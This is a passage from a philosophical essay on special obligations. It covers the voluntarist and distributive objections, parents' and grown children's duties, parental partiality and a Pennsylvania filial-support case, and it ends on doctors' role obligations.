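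Other voluntarists say that friends and relatives have made unspoken promises, much as Locke thought that people tacitly consent to their government. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued that silence or an everyday act counts as consent only if the person knows that the situation calls for consent, knows what would express it and by when, and can refuse without extraordinary cost. Two people who start having lunch together meet few of these conditions, and a baby meets none. Counting the acceptance of benefits as agreement does not help much either, since a baby can hardly refuse food.

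A more promising suggestion is that people build up commitments through many small acts. A woman could have declined each lunch, each confidence and each lift to the hospital, and no single one bound her, but together they made her a friend with a friend's obligations. Jeske thinks this accounts for friendship without turning it into a contract. Brogaard (2021), in *Practical Identity and Duties of Love*, defends another account that she considers consistent with voluntarism. On her view, two adults have a close relationship when both know that each has a robust desire to promote the other's interests, and when this desire comes from the values that make them who they are. Someone who neglected a friend would then be untrue to herself. Brogaard does not require babies to return the concern, so a loving parent has duties to a newborn. But a father who never cared about his son seems to have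 no such duty on this account, even though he is the kind of father most people would be quickest to blame.

These proposals do little to explain obligations to siblings, ageing parents or compatriots. Voluntarists can deny that such obligations exist, but Scheffler notes that they then depart from common sense both by rejecting some obligations that people believe in and by explaining the others in a way that those people would not recognise. Voluntarists also cannot easily justify the rejected obligations by appealing to another source, such as gratitude. Children do not choose to be brought up, so a debt of gratitude for their upbringing is as unchosen as the family tie.

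### The reading group

The remaining reply is to reject premise 2 and say that some obligations are unchosen. According to Scheffler, ordinary moral opinion holds that people are born into families and societies that have claims on them, and that these claims cannot all be turned into contracts without distorting them. But this reply may allow too many obligations. If a tie can bind a woman without her choosing it, perhaps her neighbours can bind her just by announcing that she has such a tie.

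Jeske imagines that her neighbours set up the West Side Reading Group, which meets once a month in a coffee house, and declare that everyone living in her part of town is a member. Members must attend a certain number of meetings a year, join in the discussion and recommend books. It is hard to believe that she now has to go.

This is a problem for a natural way of telling which unchosen roles bind people. The philosopher Michael Hardimon proposed that an unchosen social role can create obligations if people would accept it on reflection because they would judge it meaningful, rational or good. His test excludes the concentration camp commandant. But the reading group is fair and has worthwhile aims, and Jeske, who is well read, would have something to contribute. So a role can be good without binding the person who occupies it.

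A defender of unchosen obligations therefore needs to find something that a family has and the reading group lacks, which might be a shared history. A girl doesn't choose her baby brother, but by the time they are adults they have lived together for years, while she and the reading group may share only a postcode. This would explain why she owes her brother something, but not why she would owe anything to a brother she had never met. Shared history also fits compatriots badly, because most of them never meet. They are usually fellow citizens because of where they were born and rules that other people wrote, so a country seems to resemble the reading group more than it resembles a family.

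Dependence is another candidate, since a baby needs its parents but nobody needs Jeske to be at the coffee house. But if dependence is what matters, the obligation may derive from a duty everyone has to protect people who depend on them.

### What C loses when A and B join a group

The distributive objection concerns people outside the relationship. In Scheffler's example, A, B and C begin with no ties to one another, so they owe one another only general duties and each has an equal claim on the other two. A and B, but not C, then join the In Group, the kind of group that people ordinarily think creates special obligations.

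A must now put B's interests ahead of C's in many situations, and B must do the same for A, so C's claims on A and B are weaker than before and weaker than the claims A and B have on each other. They are also weaker than the claims A and B have on C, which haven't changed because C has no associates of his own to put first.

How much the group means to A and B is a poor justification for this, because the more rewarding they find it, the worse off C already was for being left out. If membership also creates obligations, A and B get a second advantage.

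The complaint is stronger if A and B are also richer than C, because their obligations then direct help towards people who need it less. C could start a group with other poor people, but if each group looked after its own members, the gap between rich and poor would remain. Many people take this objection seriously when citizens of rich countries look after one another and largely ignore poverty abroad. Scheffler sees no reason why it should not apply to rich families too.

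Set out in premises, the objection is:

1. If A and B have special obligations to each other, each must often put the other ahead of C.
2. This leaves C worse off than he would be if they had only general duties.
3. C is already worse off than they are, because he lacks their relationship, or has less money, or both.
4. Morality cannot require people to add to the advantages of the better off at the expense of someone needier.
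5. So A and B do not have these obligations where C would lose by them.

The distributive objection applies however A and B acquired their obligations. Even if they signed a contract, C did not, so making every special obligation voluntary would not answer his complaint. Scheffler explains that voluntarists see relationships as demanding and ask whether the person agreed to the demands, while people who press the distributive objection see how rewarding relationships are and regard the chance to make sacrifices for a friend as a luxury.

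Seth Lazar, in *Do Associative Duties Really Not Matter?*, distinguishes three losses for C. A and B are less likely to do C favours that go beyond duty, because they concentrate on each other. When A can carry out a general duty to only one of B and C, C used to have an even chance of being helped and now has no chance. A's special obligation to B will also sometimes override a general duty to C.

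Lazar denies that any of this gives C a legitimate complaint. C was never entitled to favours, or to win ties. If A's obligation to B is genuine and outweighs A's duty to C, C was not entitled to A's help either. Lazar also thinks it is a mistake to treat duties as goods to be shared out like money. A has a duty not to kill B because B's life matters, not because a ban on killing B is part of a fair distribution of duties.

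He is right about the favours but less convincing about ties, because two people in equal danger may each be owed an equal chance of rescue, and C no longer has one. The last reply assumes that A's obligation to B is genuine, which the objection disputes.

Lazar also rejects the starting point of the example. People are born into families, so there was never a time when everyone had only general duties and C was better off. But C can complain without ever having been better off. An orphan can compare her position with that of classmates who have parents, whichever duties came first.

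### Owing more to some without owing less to others

C would have less to complain about if he still got everything he was owed. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that people have several basic duties that do not all derive from one principle. Besides a duty of benevolence, a man has duties to his creditors, his wife, his children, his friends, his fellow countrymen and those to whom he has made promises. Jeske uses this to suggest that when A becomes B's friend, A owes B more but need not owe C any less. She adds that members also take on the burden of helping one another, so they may gain no overall advantage over outsiders. This is doubtful for most friendships, which people value because both friends gain.

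Suppose A has £1,000 to spare and a general duty to give £200 to people in severe poverty, including C. A also has an obligation to lend B £500. A can do both, and C loses only what A might have given him beyond what the general duty requires. But if A has only £600, he is £100 short, and the fact that his obligation to B is additional to his general duty does not resolve the conflict between them.

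One solution is to rank the duties. Lazar quotes the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who holds that special relationships can increase what people owe their associates but cannot decrease what they owe everyone else. On this view, the £200 is safe and B gets £400. This protects C completely, but general duties then always override special obligations, however close the relationship. Lazar doubts that calling special obligations "additional" can justify this ranking. If "additional" means that they arise later, people's duties to their parents should always override their duties to their children, which is implausible. Comparing special obligations to a promise to commit murder, which gives nobody a reason to murder, does not help either. Such a promise fails because people cannot cancel their existing duties by an act of will, but obligations that come from the value of a relationship do not arise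 from an act of will.

Niko Kolodny argued in *Do Associative Duties Matter?* (2002) that the conflict may never arise. Suppose A has eight units of money, and B, C and D have none. A and B are associates, as are C and D, and both the special obligation and the general duty call for equal shares. A first gives B four units, leaving 4, 4, 0, 0. But A's obligation to give B money did not entitle B to keep it, and B has general duties too, so A and B each pass on two units and everyone ends up with two.

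This is ingenious, but Lazar shows that it depends heavily on the details. If B is a small child with no general duties, B keeps the four units. A then gives away two of his own, and the result is 2, 4, 1, 1. Parents also give children attention and security, which the children cannot pass on to someone poorer. The special obligation may also require more than the general duty. Suppose associates must raise each other to four units, while everybody must raise everybody else to at least one. A and B need eight units between them and C and D need at least two, but there are only eight in total.

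### Whether friendship needs obligations

Another reply is that nobody could have rewarding relationships without these obligations. On this view, A and B could not be friends unless each was committed to putting the other first in some matters, so their claims on each other are part of the friendship rather than an extra benefit. Friendship is one of the greatest human goods, so morality must permit such commitments, and the commitments create the obligations.

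Scheffler finds several weaknesses in this defence. Accepting it means conceding nearly everything to the voluntarist, because it implies that parents have special duties to their children only if they have made a commitment to them. C's interests may also limit which commitments A and B are permitted to make. And so far the defence supports only a prerogative to favour friends, not an obligation.

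A defender could compare friendship with promising. People make promises partly to assure others that they can be relied on, and friends may need similar assurance that each considers himself bound. Scheffler replies, on behalf of people like C, that love often provides enough assurance. Even where friends need to believe they have obligations, the belief's usefulness would not make it true.

### Whether equality is on C's side

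In *Boundaries and Allegiances* (2001), Scheffler argued that equality and special obligations are in genuine tension, and that people should look for a reasonable accommodation between them. In *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* (2008), Abizadeh and Gilabert deny that the two conflict.

Abizadeh and Gilabert distinguish between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it unconditionally. Living with art may be good for its own sake, but still do nothing for someone forced to live with art she hates. Friendship is good for its own sake as part of a good human life, but an abusive relationship lacks this value and creates no obligations, as Scheffler agreed. Abizadeh and Gilabert then argue that if relationships matter morally because they are part of people's well-being, and everyone's well-being matters equally, the well-being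 of C, who is outside A and B's relationship, must count too. That relationship can therefore create special obligations only if it respects certain moral limits, some of which come from equality.

Abizadeh and Gilabert accept that A's obligation to B may still conflict with a duty to relieve C's poverty. But both duties come from taking people's basic goods seriously, so they regard this as a conflict within equality. A relationship with an immoral purpose creates no obligations, but a decent one that happens to leave C in poverty does, and A must weigh these against what he owes C. Which weighs more depends on how important the relationship is, how desperate and how much poorer C is, and whether A is merely failing to help C or is contributing to his poverty. They add that C also has a claim to the conditions he needs to form relationships of his own, which at least addresses the first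 of his two disadvantages.

Patti Tamara Lenard and Margaret Moore replied in 2009 that the tension cannot be eliminated. Lenard returned to the point in *Special Relationships, Motivation and the Pursuit of Global Egalitarianism* (2013), a commentary on a book by Gilabert. She spends time reading to her baby daughter, who is far luckier than many other babies, when she could spend it pressing for a fairer world. Gilabert had written that special obligations depend on certain background moral conditions, and the world does not meet them. Lenard thinks this cannot make it wrong to read to her daughter.

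She also questions which relationships qualify. Gilabert counted friendship and family among the basic goods but not nationality, which he regarded as an accident of history. Lenard answers that who a person's parents are is also an accident, and she would give individuals some leeway to decide which relationships are extremely important. That leeway would let A and B include the In Group, since they already think it is extremely important.

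In *Response to my Critics*, Gilabert (2013) accepts that pro tanto principles protecting relationships can conflict with pro tanto principles of fair distribution. He denies only that special obligations conflict with the underlying idea of moral equality, and asks how anyone could prove that the tension cannot be eliminated.

The two sides now agree that a mother with one free evening can face competing claims, and partly disagree about what to call the conflict. It also matters whether C's poverty cancels A's obligation to B or only outweighs it. Abizadeh and Gilabert are not entirely clear about this. They treat rich people's neglect of the poor as a case in which special obligations never arise, but in their detailed version of the A, B and C case, A has to weigh his obligation to B against his duty to C. Lenard's worry is serious if poverty cancels special obligations, and much less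 so if it only outweighs them. The second view is more plausible, because a mother who misses bedtime for urgent relief work may be doing the right thing but still owes her daughter an explanation.

Brogaard rejects the moral limits altogether. She discusses the film *Death in Brunswick*, in which Carl accidentally stabs a man and his friend Dave helps him hide the body and deceive the dead man's family. She argues that Dave behaves badly but does not fail as a friend, and that his duty to Carl conflicts with his moral duties. She concludes that some duties of close relationships are not moral duties. This frees them from moral conditions, but it also weakens A's duty to B against C's claim, because only C's claim is then a moral one.

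### When there is not enough for everyone

Real shortages are easy to find. Lazar describes a father whose teenage son needs constant care, which leaves the father little time to campaign for better institutions for the world's poor. He also describes a mother whose adult daughter is addicted to drugs or gambling. The mother can take on extra work for cash, which will pay for the help her daughter needs if she doesn't declare it. If she does, much of the money will go in taxes that help other people. Lazar thinks it isn't obvious what either parent ought to do, and that one real quandary of this sort refutes both the claim that special and general duties never clash and the claim that general duties always win. The father is the better example, because the mother would have to cheat on her taxes to help her daughter.

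Kolodny's reply fails in such cases, since the son cannot pass on his father's care. The claim that A owes B more without owing C less holds only as long as A can meet both obligations. A more modest form of Ross's view still holds, because the father can have two real duties even when he can carry out only one. It does not specify which he should carry out, and Jeske doubts that any general rule for weighing them exists.

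The appeal to the value of relationships is easiest to defend when relationships require few material resources. Gilabert points out that people can pursue them extensively without using a disproportionate share of those resources. Reading to a child costs almost nothing, so C's poverty is a much weaker objection to bedtime stories than to expensive school fees. But time can be scarce too, as it is for the father. His case is somewhat stronger in light of Abizadeh and Gilabert's questions, since he is close to his son and is not making anyone poorer. It may also matter that his son needs him in particular, whereas anyone with money can help C. But C will get no help if everyone with money reasons this way.

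## What parents and children owe each other

People doubt their obligations to their children less than almost any other special obligation. Jeske notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people seem to reserve their harshest moral criticism for parents who fail their children, and perhaps expect more sacrifice from parents than from anyone else. But it is hard to say why a particular adult, rather than another, owes this care to a particular child. In many families the same two people conceive the child, want it and bring it up, so nobody has to ask which of these facts creates the obligation. The question arises for accidental fathers, sperm donors and adoptive parents because only some of these facts are true of them.

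### Causing a child to exist

The philosopher David Archard distinguishes two kinds of duty that usually go together. A parental obligation is a duty to ensure that somebody acts as a parent to the child, while parental responsibilities are the duties of bringing the child up from day to day. A woman who gives birth and finds a good adoptive couple has met her parental obligation, although she will never have parental responsibilities. *Procreation and Parenthood*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that people may therefore sometimes give up a child, provided they arrange for others to care for it.

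Archard thinks this obligation falls on the people who cause the child to exist. This causal account relies on a principle that most people accept in other cases. *A lost cause?* (Baron, 2020) quotes the philosopher James Nelson, who says that if you run over your neighbour with a motorcycle or smash her Ming vases, there is little doubt that you have to put things right. Similarly, parents cause a helpless baby to exist, and so they cause its need for care.

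But many people help to cause a child's existence. Jeske imagines a landlord who rents a flat to a couple, giving them the privacy to start a family. The landlord helped to cause the child's existence, but he plainly has no parental obligations. We could say the same of the friend who introduced the couple.

Defenders of the causal account therefore need a narrower notion of cause that excludes the landlord but includes the parents. Nelson suggests that providing sperm or an egg counts because it is so close to conception and because the two parents' actions are together enough to bring it about. Baron answers that this is false of couples who use IVF, since their actions don't lead to conception until a technician brings the egg and sperm together. By choosing which sperm meets which egg, the technician also helps determine which child will exist. Lindsey Porter, who defends a causal account,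 accepts that the technician has a duty to ensure that the child receives care, and even a pro tanto obligation to be its parent. Most people would find that absurd. A causal theorist could stipulate that only the providers of egg and sperm count, but then something other than causing the child seems to matter.

Archard's distinction makes the technician's case less absurd, because a duty to see that a child has parents is much lighter than a duty to be a parent. A clinic would be wrong to ignore whether its patients could look after a baby. But the distinction doesn't help with the landlord, who seems to have no special duty to the child at all.

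Millum (2008), in *How Do We Acquire Parental Responsibilities?*, raises a different problem for the view that parents owe their children care because they caused them to exist. A driver who negligently runs over someone's foot owes her medical care even if she can pay for it herself, because he caused the injury. If parents owed their children care for the same reason, a prosperous woman of forty could demand that her parents pay her rent. Most people think, however, that parents' duties shrink as children learn to manage alone. Weinberg, in *The Endless Umbilical Cord*, considers how long the duties last. She traces them to parents' exposing their children to life's risks, which continue after eighteen.

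### Taking on the role

Elizabeth Brake thinks causal theorists cannot show that causing a child to exist obliges someone to bring it up. In her view, people acquire special obligations either by undertaking them or by having to compensate somebody for a harm. If creating a needy child does call for compensation, the creator owes only what Brake calls procreative costs, which would keep the child alive until it is independent and give it a minimally decent life. Parents owe their children much more, including a close daily relationship and personal supervision. Brake also thinks that treating a mother's care as compensation distorts the relationship.

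The remaining explanation is voluntary undertaking. According to Brake, people become parents, in the moral sense, by taking on the role of parent, and the laws and customs of their society determine what the role requires. This answers the voluntarist objection, at least for parents, because nobody has the obligation without having accepted it. It also fits how parents usually think. In *Voluntariness as the Moral Basis of Parental Obligations*, Sakamoto reports Brake's observation that parents often do things simply because that is what a parent does.

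Bernard Prusak replies that Brake has set the compensation too low. People who have a child expose it, without its consent, to the hardships of a human life. He argues that they owe the child help in becoming "content with his condition", which takes a loving relationship and not just money in a trust fund. He concludes that people who bring a child into the world have a prima facie duty to form an affectionate bond with it themselves, not merely to find somebody else who will.

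Prusak may well be right about how much children are owed, but the people who create a child need not provide the love themselves, since adoptive parents can raise a child who is glad to be alive. *Parental Obligations*, a review of Prusak's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests that what hurts children whose parents gave them up may be discovering that they did not matter to those parents, rather than losing the biological tie. If so, a destitute sixteen-year-old who agonises over her baby's adoption has not wronged the baby, but a man who never asks what became of his child has perhaps wronged that child.

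### Accidents, donors and adoption

Millum describes a man called Gaston who has sex with a casual acquaintance, Loretta. He uses a condom and she takes the pill, but she becomes pregnant. Gaston offers to pay for an abortion and says he will not support a child. Loretta has the baby and sues him for child support.

The causal account implies that Gaston owes the child something because he helped cause its existence. But he took every precaution expected of him, and taking precautions normally excuses people from blame. In *Procreative Ethics*, Brake describes an argument that women are not morally responsible for a fetus if they used contraception, and asks whether the same reasoning applies to men who took precautions. She defended men like Gaston on this basis in earlier work.

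Most people would be reluctant to free Gaston of all responsibility. Brake's argument about procreative costs doesn't require this, because it shows only that causing a child to exist does not by itself make someone a parent. Gaston might still owe what it costs to keep the child alive and reasonably well. A court that orders monthly payments is asking for roughly this, and no court can order him to be a loving father. His precautions make it harder to say why he should pay the full amount, but they don't reduce the child's need for the money.

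Another explanation, from Millum, is that people can take on a duty by doing something their community understands as taking it on, even if they don't intend to. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever he was thinking, as long as he knew or should have known what the gesture meant and was under no undue pressure. Millum thinks that in Britain and North America a man who has sex takes on responsibility for any child that results in the same way. Sperm donors, landlords and midwives do not, because their communities don't regard what they do as accepting a parent's duties.

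Millum's account handles a wide range of cases with one idea, but it makes children's claims depend heavily on custom. For example, England's new Poor Law of 1834 made unmarried mothers almost solely responsible for their children. Millum can say that a woman with no tolerable alternative did not freely accept this burden, and that the community must look after any child nobody has accepted. But the account also seems to imply that a father who walked away in 1835 had no parental duties, if custom really did excuse him. Millum would criticise the custom, but many people would also criticise the father.

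Pregnancy also poses a problem for the idea that parents accept their obligations voluntarily. Sakamoto, who largely agrees with Brake, points out that pregnancy may change a woman before she has decided anything, and that abortion may be illegal or bring social penalties where she lives. She draws on the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, who argues that many of the responsibilities people have to those close to them are neither forced on them nor chosen. That seems to describe a mother who never decided to become a parent but has got up for the baby every night for a month. Kennedy, in *Willing Mothers*, also begins from the number of unintended pregnancies but defends voluntarism, arguing that parents must take on their obligations willingly.

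The accounts disagree more sharply about sperm donation. If causing a child to exist creates the obligation, a donor has it as much as Gaston does, and Prusak says that a donor has "much to answer for". Brake can say that the donor never took on the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) describes a case that favours her account. Bruce stores sperm before risky medical treatment, a clinic mixes it up with a donor's, and a stranger named Bessie has a child from it. It is hard to believe that Bruce must help raise the child.

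Donors may still owe something less than parenthood. Daniel Groll argues that donors should reveal their identity to the resulting children, because many people conceived this way care a great deal about knowing it, and the knowledge helps them decide what kind of person to be. In 2025 Brake and Daniela Cutas discussed what people owe their genetic relatives in general. Groll's argument raises the worry that other close relatives might have the same duty. If a donor refuses to be identified but his sister would be just as informative, perhaps the child has a claim on her. That would be strange if the duty came from fatherhood, and it suggests that the donor's duty rests on the child's interest in information the donor happens to have.

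Adoption is the easiest case for Brake, because adoptive parents explicitly accept the role. A causal theorist has to allow a second way of becoming a parent to account for it. But Brake has difficulty with birth parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a couple who conceive by accident, plan throughout the pregnancy to give the baby up, and change their minds fifteen minutes after the birth. On a strict voluntarist view, they are not the baby's parents during those fifteen minutes.

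We can describe this couple better with Archard's distinction. They had to make sure the baby had parents from birth because they had brought it into the world. When they decided to keep it, they also took on the responsibility of raising it themselves. This view combines a causal account of the first duty with a voluntarist account of the second, and it gives sensible answers about Gaston and adoptive parents. The landlord is still a problem for it, because the first duty needs a principled limit. Both accounts are reductionist, since they derive what a mother owes from general principles about answering for what one has caused and keeping one's commitments.

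### How far parents may favour their children

Parents do much more for their children than meet their needs, and some of what they do gives their children an advantage over others. In *Legitimate Parental Partiality*, the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift ask how much of this favouritism egalitarians should accept. They ask what goods a close relationship between parent and child makes possible, and then what favouritism that relationship requires, rather than assuming that whatever parents want for their children is acceptable.

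The relationship benefits both parent and child. A child needs an adult who loves that child in particular. A parent gets to be responsible for a child's life as a whole and receives a kind of trust and spontaneous affection that no friendship or job can replace. Brighouse and Swift think these goods matter more than fair competition for jobs and status, so parents have a right to do what the relationship requires even if other children's prospects suffer by comparison.

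Reading bedtime stories is their best-known example. A mother who reads to her son every night learns what frightens him and what makes him laugh, and they may share a joke about one of the characters for years. He will probably also do better at school, which puts classmates whose parents don't read to them at a disadvantage. But a government that stopped parents from reading to their children would be interfering with the kind of closeness that makes families valuable.

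An elite private school adds little to the relationship between parent and child. The mother pays, but other people teach her son, and the two of them could be just as close if he went to the school down the road. A large bequest contributes even less, since it usually arrives after the parent has died. Brighouse and Swift conclude that parents have no right to confer these advantages, and that the state may restrict them for the sake of equality. Their 2014 book, *Family Values*, describes the aim as "breaking the connection" between the goods of family life and the other advantages that families pass on, according to *What Justifies the Family* in The Philosophers' Magazine.

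The amount of inequality does not determine where they draw the line. Even if bedtime stories widened the gap between children more than school fees did, parents would still have a right to read them, and the state would have to reduce the gap in other ways, perhaps by paying for reading help for other children.

No single activity is necessary for closeness between parents and children. Many loving families never read together, so it is not obvious why bedtime stories deserve protection when school fees do not. Brighouse and Swift can reply that families need plenty of room for ordinary life together, which they would not have if parents had to check each game or conversation for its effect on equality. That reply is convincing about stories, but it leaves unclear which other activities deserve protection. A rich father may be closest to his daughter on expensive trips to Italy, where she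 also picks up the language. Another father may spend every bedtime drilling his son for an entrance exam, which keeps them together but is more like paying for a tutor.

Sarah Stroud disputes how narrowly Brighouse and Swift limit parents' rights to confer advantage, as Brighouse and Swift (2015) acknowledge in a reply to critics. The limit is open to objection because parents who love a child want its life to go well, as well as wanting to be close to it. A bus driver who works extra shifts to pay for a better school may regard those shifts as the most loving thing she does. If the law stopped everyone from buying such schooling, she could show her love in other ways, and her son would not fall behind children whose parents had paid. But other parents in her society do pay, so her son would fall behind if she alone held back. Each parent's effort to get ahead can leave all the children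 no better placed, a version of a dilemma that Parfit made famous. Brighouse and Swift's argument therefore supports a law against buying advantages better than it supports criticizing individual parents who buy them while it is legal.

According to the Notre Dame review of the 2010 collection, Colin Macleod argues that parents' devotion conflicts with justice mainly because resources are unfairly distributed to begin with. If every family had a fair share, parents could spend as much of theirs on their children as they liked. This would remove the advantage that rich children have over poor ones, but two couples with equal incomes might still spend very different amounts on their children, and the children of the couple who preferred holidays would have done nothing to deserve worse chances. Brighouse and Swift's view deals with this problem better, because they consider equality between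 children as well as between households.

Anca Gheaus asks why, if being a parent is so valuable and children's welfare matters so much, each newborn should not go to the best available parents. Brighouse and Swift can answer that adults who would be only good enough parents also have a strong interest in raising a child. But this shows only that they should have some child to raise, not that they should keep the one they conceived. A review of *Family Values* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Brighouse and Swift treat the choice of parents for a particular child as a separate question. Gheaus has suggested that a woman already has an intimate relationship with the baby she has carried, which would be a reason not to separate them.

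Brighouse and Swift explain very well why any parent may favour the child he or she is raising, but their argument has a central gap, because they need Archard, Brake or somebody else to explain which child that is. Their explanation is also impartial at the second order, since it derives the permission to favour one's own child from everyone's interest in loving family relationships.

### What grown children owe

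Children do not cause their parents to exist or agree to be their children, so neither the causal account nor the voluntarist one has an obvious counterpart for children's duties to their parents. Brake accepts this. According to Sakamoto, Brake thinks the roles people are born into involve virtue but no corresponding rights, so a good son would look after his elderly mother, but she would have no right to his care.

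Most people believe parents have some claim on their adult children, but their confidence depends on what the parent was like and what the parent needs. Three hypothetical daughters illustrate this. Anna's father lived at home but ignored her throughout her childhood, and now he is lonely. Beth's mother worked nights for fifteen years to keep her at school. Carol's mother was kind and reasonably well off, but now has dementia and needs care that would use up all of Carol's savings.

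The oldest idea is that children owe their parents a debt for the cost of bringing them up. On this account, Beth owes a great deal and Anna owes little, which sounds right. But the account also has strange results. If Beth had a sister who was often ill as a child, the sister would owe their mother more, just because she was more expensive to look after. And once Carol had given her mother care worth as much as her mother had spent on her, she could stop visiting without doing anything wrong.

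In *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (1979), Jane English argued that children do not owe their parents a debt for raising them. In her example, Max asks Nina, a neighbour he barely knows, to take in his post while he is away. If she later asks the same of him, he owes it to her because he asked for a favour. Children do not ask their parents to raise them, so being raised is not a favour of this kind. Parents also have a duty to look after their children, and people do not usually incur a debt by receiving what they are entitled to.

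Gratitude avoids some of these problems because it is a response to someone's goodwill rather than to how much they did or gave up. We can be grateful to a nurse who was only doing her job if she did it with unusual kindness. On the gratitude account, Beth has very good reason to do a lot for her mother. Anna has hardly any reason to do the same for her father, except perhaps that he kept her fed. Carol owes her mother something even if bringing her up was easy and enjoyable, as long as her mother did it lovingly.

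It is unclear how much gratitude requires. If a stranger saves a woman's life, she should thank him and help him if he is in trouble, but few people think she has to nurse him for ten years. Jeske (1998), in *Families, Friends, and Special Obligations*, remarks that some obligations of gratitude, if there are any, may be fairly weak. If Beth had hated the school and begged her mother to stop working nights, the sacrifice would have been just as great, but it would be less clear that Beth should arrange her own life around repaying it. Gratitude therefore explains why Carol should care what happens to her mother, but does not obviously explain why she should spend all her savings on her.

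English thought that grown children's duties to their parents are the duties of friends, and "result from love between them and their parents". Friends do not owe each other repayment for past favours. What one friend should do for another depends on how much help is needed, how much the friend can give and how close they are. On this view, Anna owes her father nothing, because they have never been friends. Carol should help her mother as far as she reasonably can because they love each other, regardless of what her mother once spent on her.

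Beth's case is harder for English. Suppose that Beth and her mother quarrelled over Beth's marriage and have not spoken for years. If their friendship is over, English's view implies that Beth no longer has any duties to her mother, despite the fifteen years of night shifts. English accepted that sacrifices alone do not create duties, but many people would think that Beth should at least visit if her mother were dying. Dementia creates another problem, because Carol's mother may no longer recognise her and a friendship normally takes two people. English could say that Carol should be loyal to the friendship they had, but then the duty would no longer depend on an existing relationship.

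Jeske defends a version of English's view. She thinks English didn't explain why friendship creates obligations, and her own explanation is that friends build up commitments over time. Parents and children can do the same once the children are old enough. This also explains why a biological tie isn't enough to create obligations. If it were, Jeske argues, people would have obligations even to abusive parents, although other considerations might outweigh them.

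In *Four Theories of Filial Duty* (2006), Simon Keller rejected debt, gratitude and friendship as explanations of what children owe their parents. He argued that duties to parents are weightier than duties to friends and less a matter of choice. People can let a friendship fade when they move to another city or find they have little in common, but they can't do this as easily with their mothers. Jeske thinks Keller underestimates friendship, since many people expect more of their friends than he allows.

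Keller's alternative is the special-goods account. Parents and children can give each other goods that neither can get from anyone else, and a grown child should provide them because she is the only one who can. A care assistant can bath Carol's mother, cook for her and keep her company, but only Carol can visit as her daughter and let her see how the child she brought up has turned out. The account explains why it would be wrong for Carol to hire an excellent companion and never come herself. It also gives Beth a reason to visit her mother even after the quarrel.

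Anna's case exposes a weakness in Keller's account. Her father is lonely, and only she could give him the comfort of making peace with his daughter. If being the only person who can provide an important good is enough to create a duty, she has one, and his neglect has made it more pressing by leaving him with nobody else. Keller can avoid this conclusion by requiring that the parent and child have had a relationship in which each gave something to the other. He does say that a special relationship strengthens the reason to provide a good that nobody else can. But then the duty depends largely on the relationship, and he needs to explain why the relationship has this effect.

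Jeske also suspects that Keller's account may turn into a form of consequentialism, because anyone should provide an important benefit if nobody else can. Her test for agent-neutral reasons supports this suspicion. If another woman could give Carol's mother the same good, that woman would have the same reason to do so, so Carol's reason depends on what she is able to provide. Being a daughter matters only to the extra strength that Keller thinks the relationship gives her reason. Keller later developed a general theory of partiality that explains more about where such reasons come from.

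Carol's savings are a problem for all four accounts. If she owes her mother a debt, she owes no more than her mother spent on her, and gratitude seems too weak a reason for her to give up all her savings. English would have her consider her own resources as well as her mother's needs. On Keller's account, she has a strong duty to visit and a much weaker one to pay, because anybody's money would buy the same nursing. That seems sensible if the state or an insurer will pay. But if nobody else will, only Carol can provide the nursing as well as the visits, and her duty to pay may become as strong as her duty to visit.

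Fenton (2017) argues in *Who counts as a parent for the purposes of filial obligations?* that parents are the people who fill the role, whatever their biological ties to the child, and that a child can have more than two. So if Anna's stepfather brought her up while her father ignored her, she may owe her stepfather what most people owe their fathers. Someone with three or four devoted parents may have duties to all of them, and these could become very demanding if the parents grow old at about the same time.

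### A nursing-home bill in Pennsylvania

Some legal systems require grown children to support their parents financially. In Pennsylvania, a statute requires people who can afford it to support a spouse, child or parent who is too poor to support themselves. The state's Superior Court applied it in *Health Care and Retirement Corporation of America v. Pittas* (2012). John Pittas's mother had spent about six months in a nursing facility after a car accident and then moved to Greece, leaving much of her bill unpaid. The company that ran the facility sued her son, and the court upheld a judgment against him for about $93,000.

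Pittas argued that his mother had a husband and two other grown children who could contribute, and that her claim for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, was still undecided. The court held that the law did not require the company to pursue her other relatives first or wait for the Medicaid decision.

The judgment against Pittas rested on his mother's poverty and his ability to pay. The judges did not have to decide whether she had sacrificed a great deal for him or whether they were close, so the judgment does not fit the gratitude or friendship accounts well. It fits Keller's account least of all, since the company wanted money, which is worth no more when it comes from a son. The law is easier to justify as a way to spare taxpayers and nursing homes the expense of caring for poor elderly people. That may be a good reason to have such a law, but it has little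 to do with what Pittas owed his mother.

The statute does excuse a child from supporting a parent who abandoned him for ten years while he was a minor. This exception would not help Anna, because her father never left.

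## What doctors owe their patients

Doctors choose their profession, so the voluntarist objection threatens their obligations much less than a daughter's. But they do not choose most of their patients. A surgeon starting a night shift may take over the care of a man she has never met and soon dislikes. She still owes him careful treatment, honest answers and a visit if he gets worse in the night, and she does not owe these to a man with the same illness in a hospital across town. Her profession and her employer settled most of this before she or the patient arrived. Unlike a mother, she can also brief a colleague and hand over the work when her shift ends.

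### Roles that bind the people who hold them

Michael Hardimon's test for unchosen roles, which seems to imply that Jeske must attend her reading group, is part of a wider theory he set out in *Role Obligations* (1994). In his account, a role determines what its holder must do and also gives the obligation its force, which "flows from the role", as Simmons quotes him. He includes political, familial and occupational roles, such as citizen, sister and bus driver.

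Hardimon argued against the voluntarist account of roles, which he called the standard view. He agreed that doctors choose to take on their duties. But a new doctor accepts those duties as a package, including some she has never thought about, rather than negotiating each one. Hardimon also stressed that people identify with their roles, and so treat the role's norms as reasons. A doctor who checks a drip at three in the morning usually does it because that is a doctor's job, without recalling any promise.

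A torturer can also sign a contract and identify wholeheartedly with his work. Hardimon's requirement that a role be acceptable on reflection excludes the torturer, but it raises the suspicion that the goodness of the role alone explains the obligation. Perhaps a doctor should treat her patients simply because medicine relieves suffering, and her role only determines where she can be useful. Her obligation to them would then derive from a general reason to relieve suffering.

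The goodness of a doctor's role cannot fully explain her obligations, though. Suppose two hospitals do equally valuable work and are equally short of staff. A doctor employed by one of them is obliged to turn up for work there, but not at the other. It makes more sense to treat goodness as a condition that a role must meet before it can bind anyone. Promises work similarly. A promise to commit murder has no force, but when someone promises to return a book, the obligation comes from the promise, not from the harmlessness of returning books.

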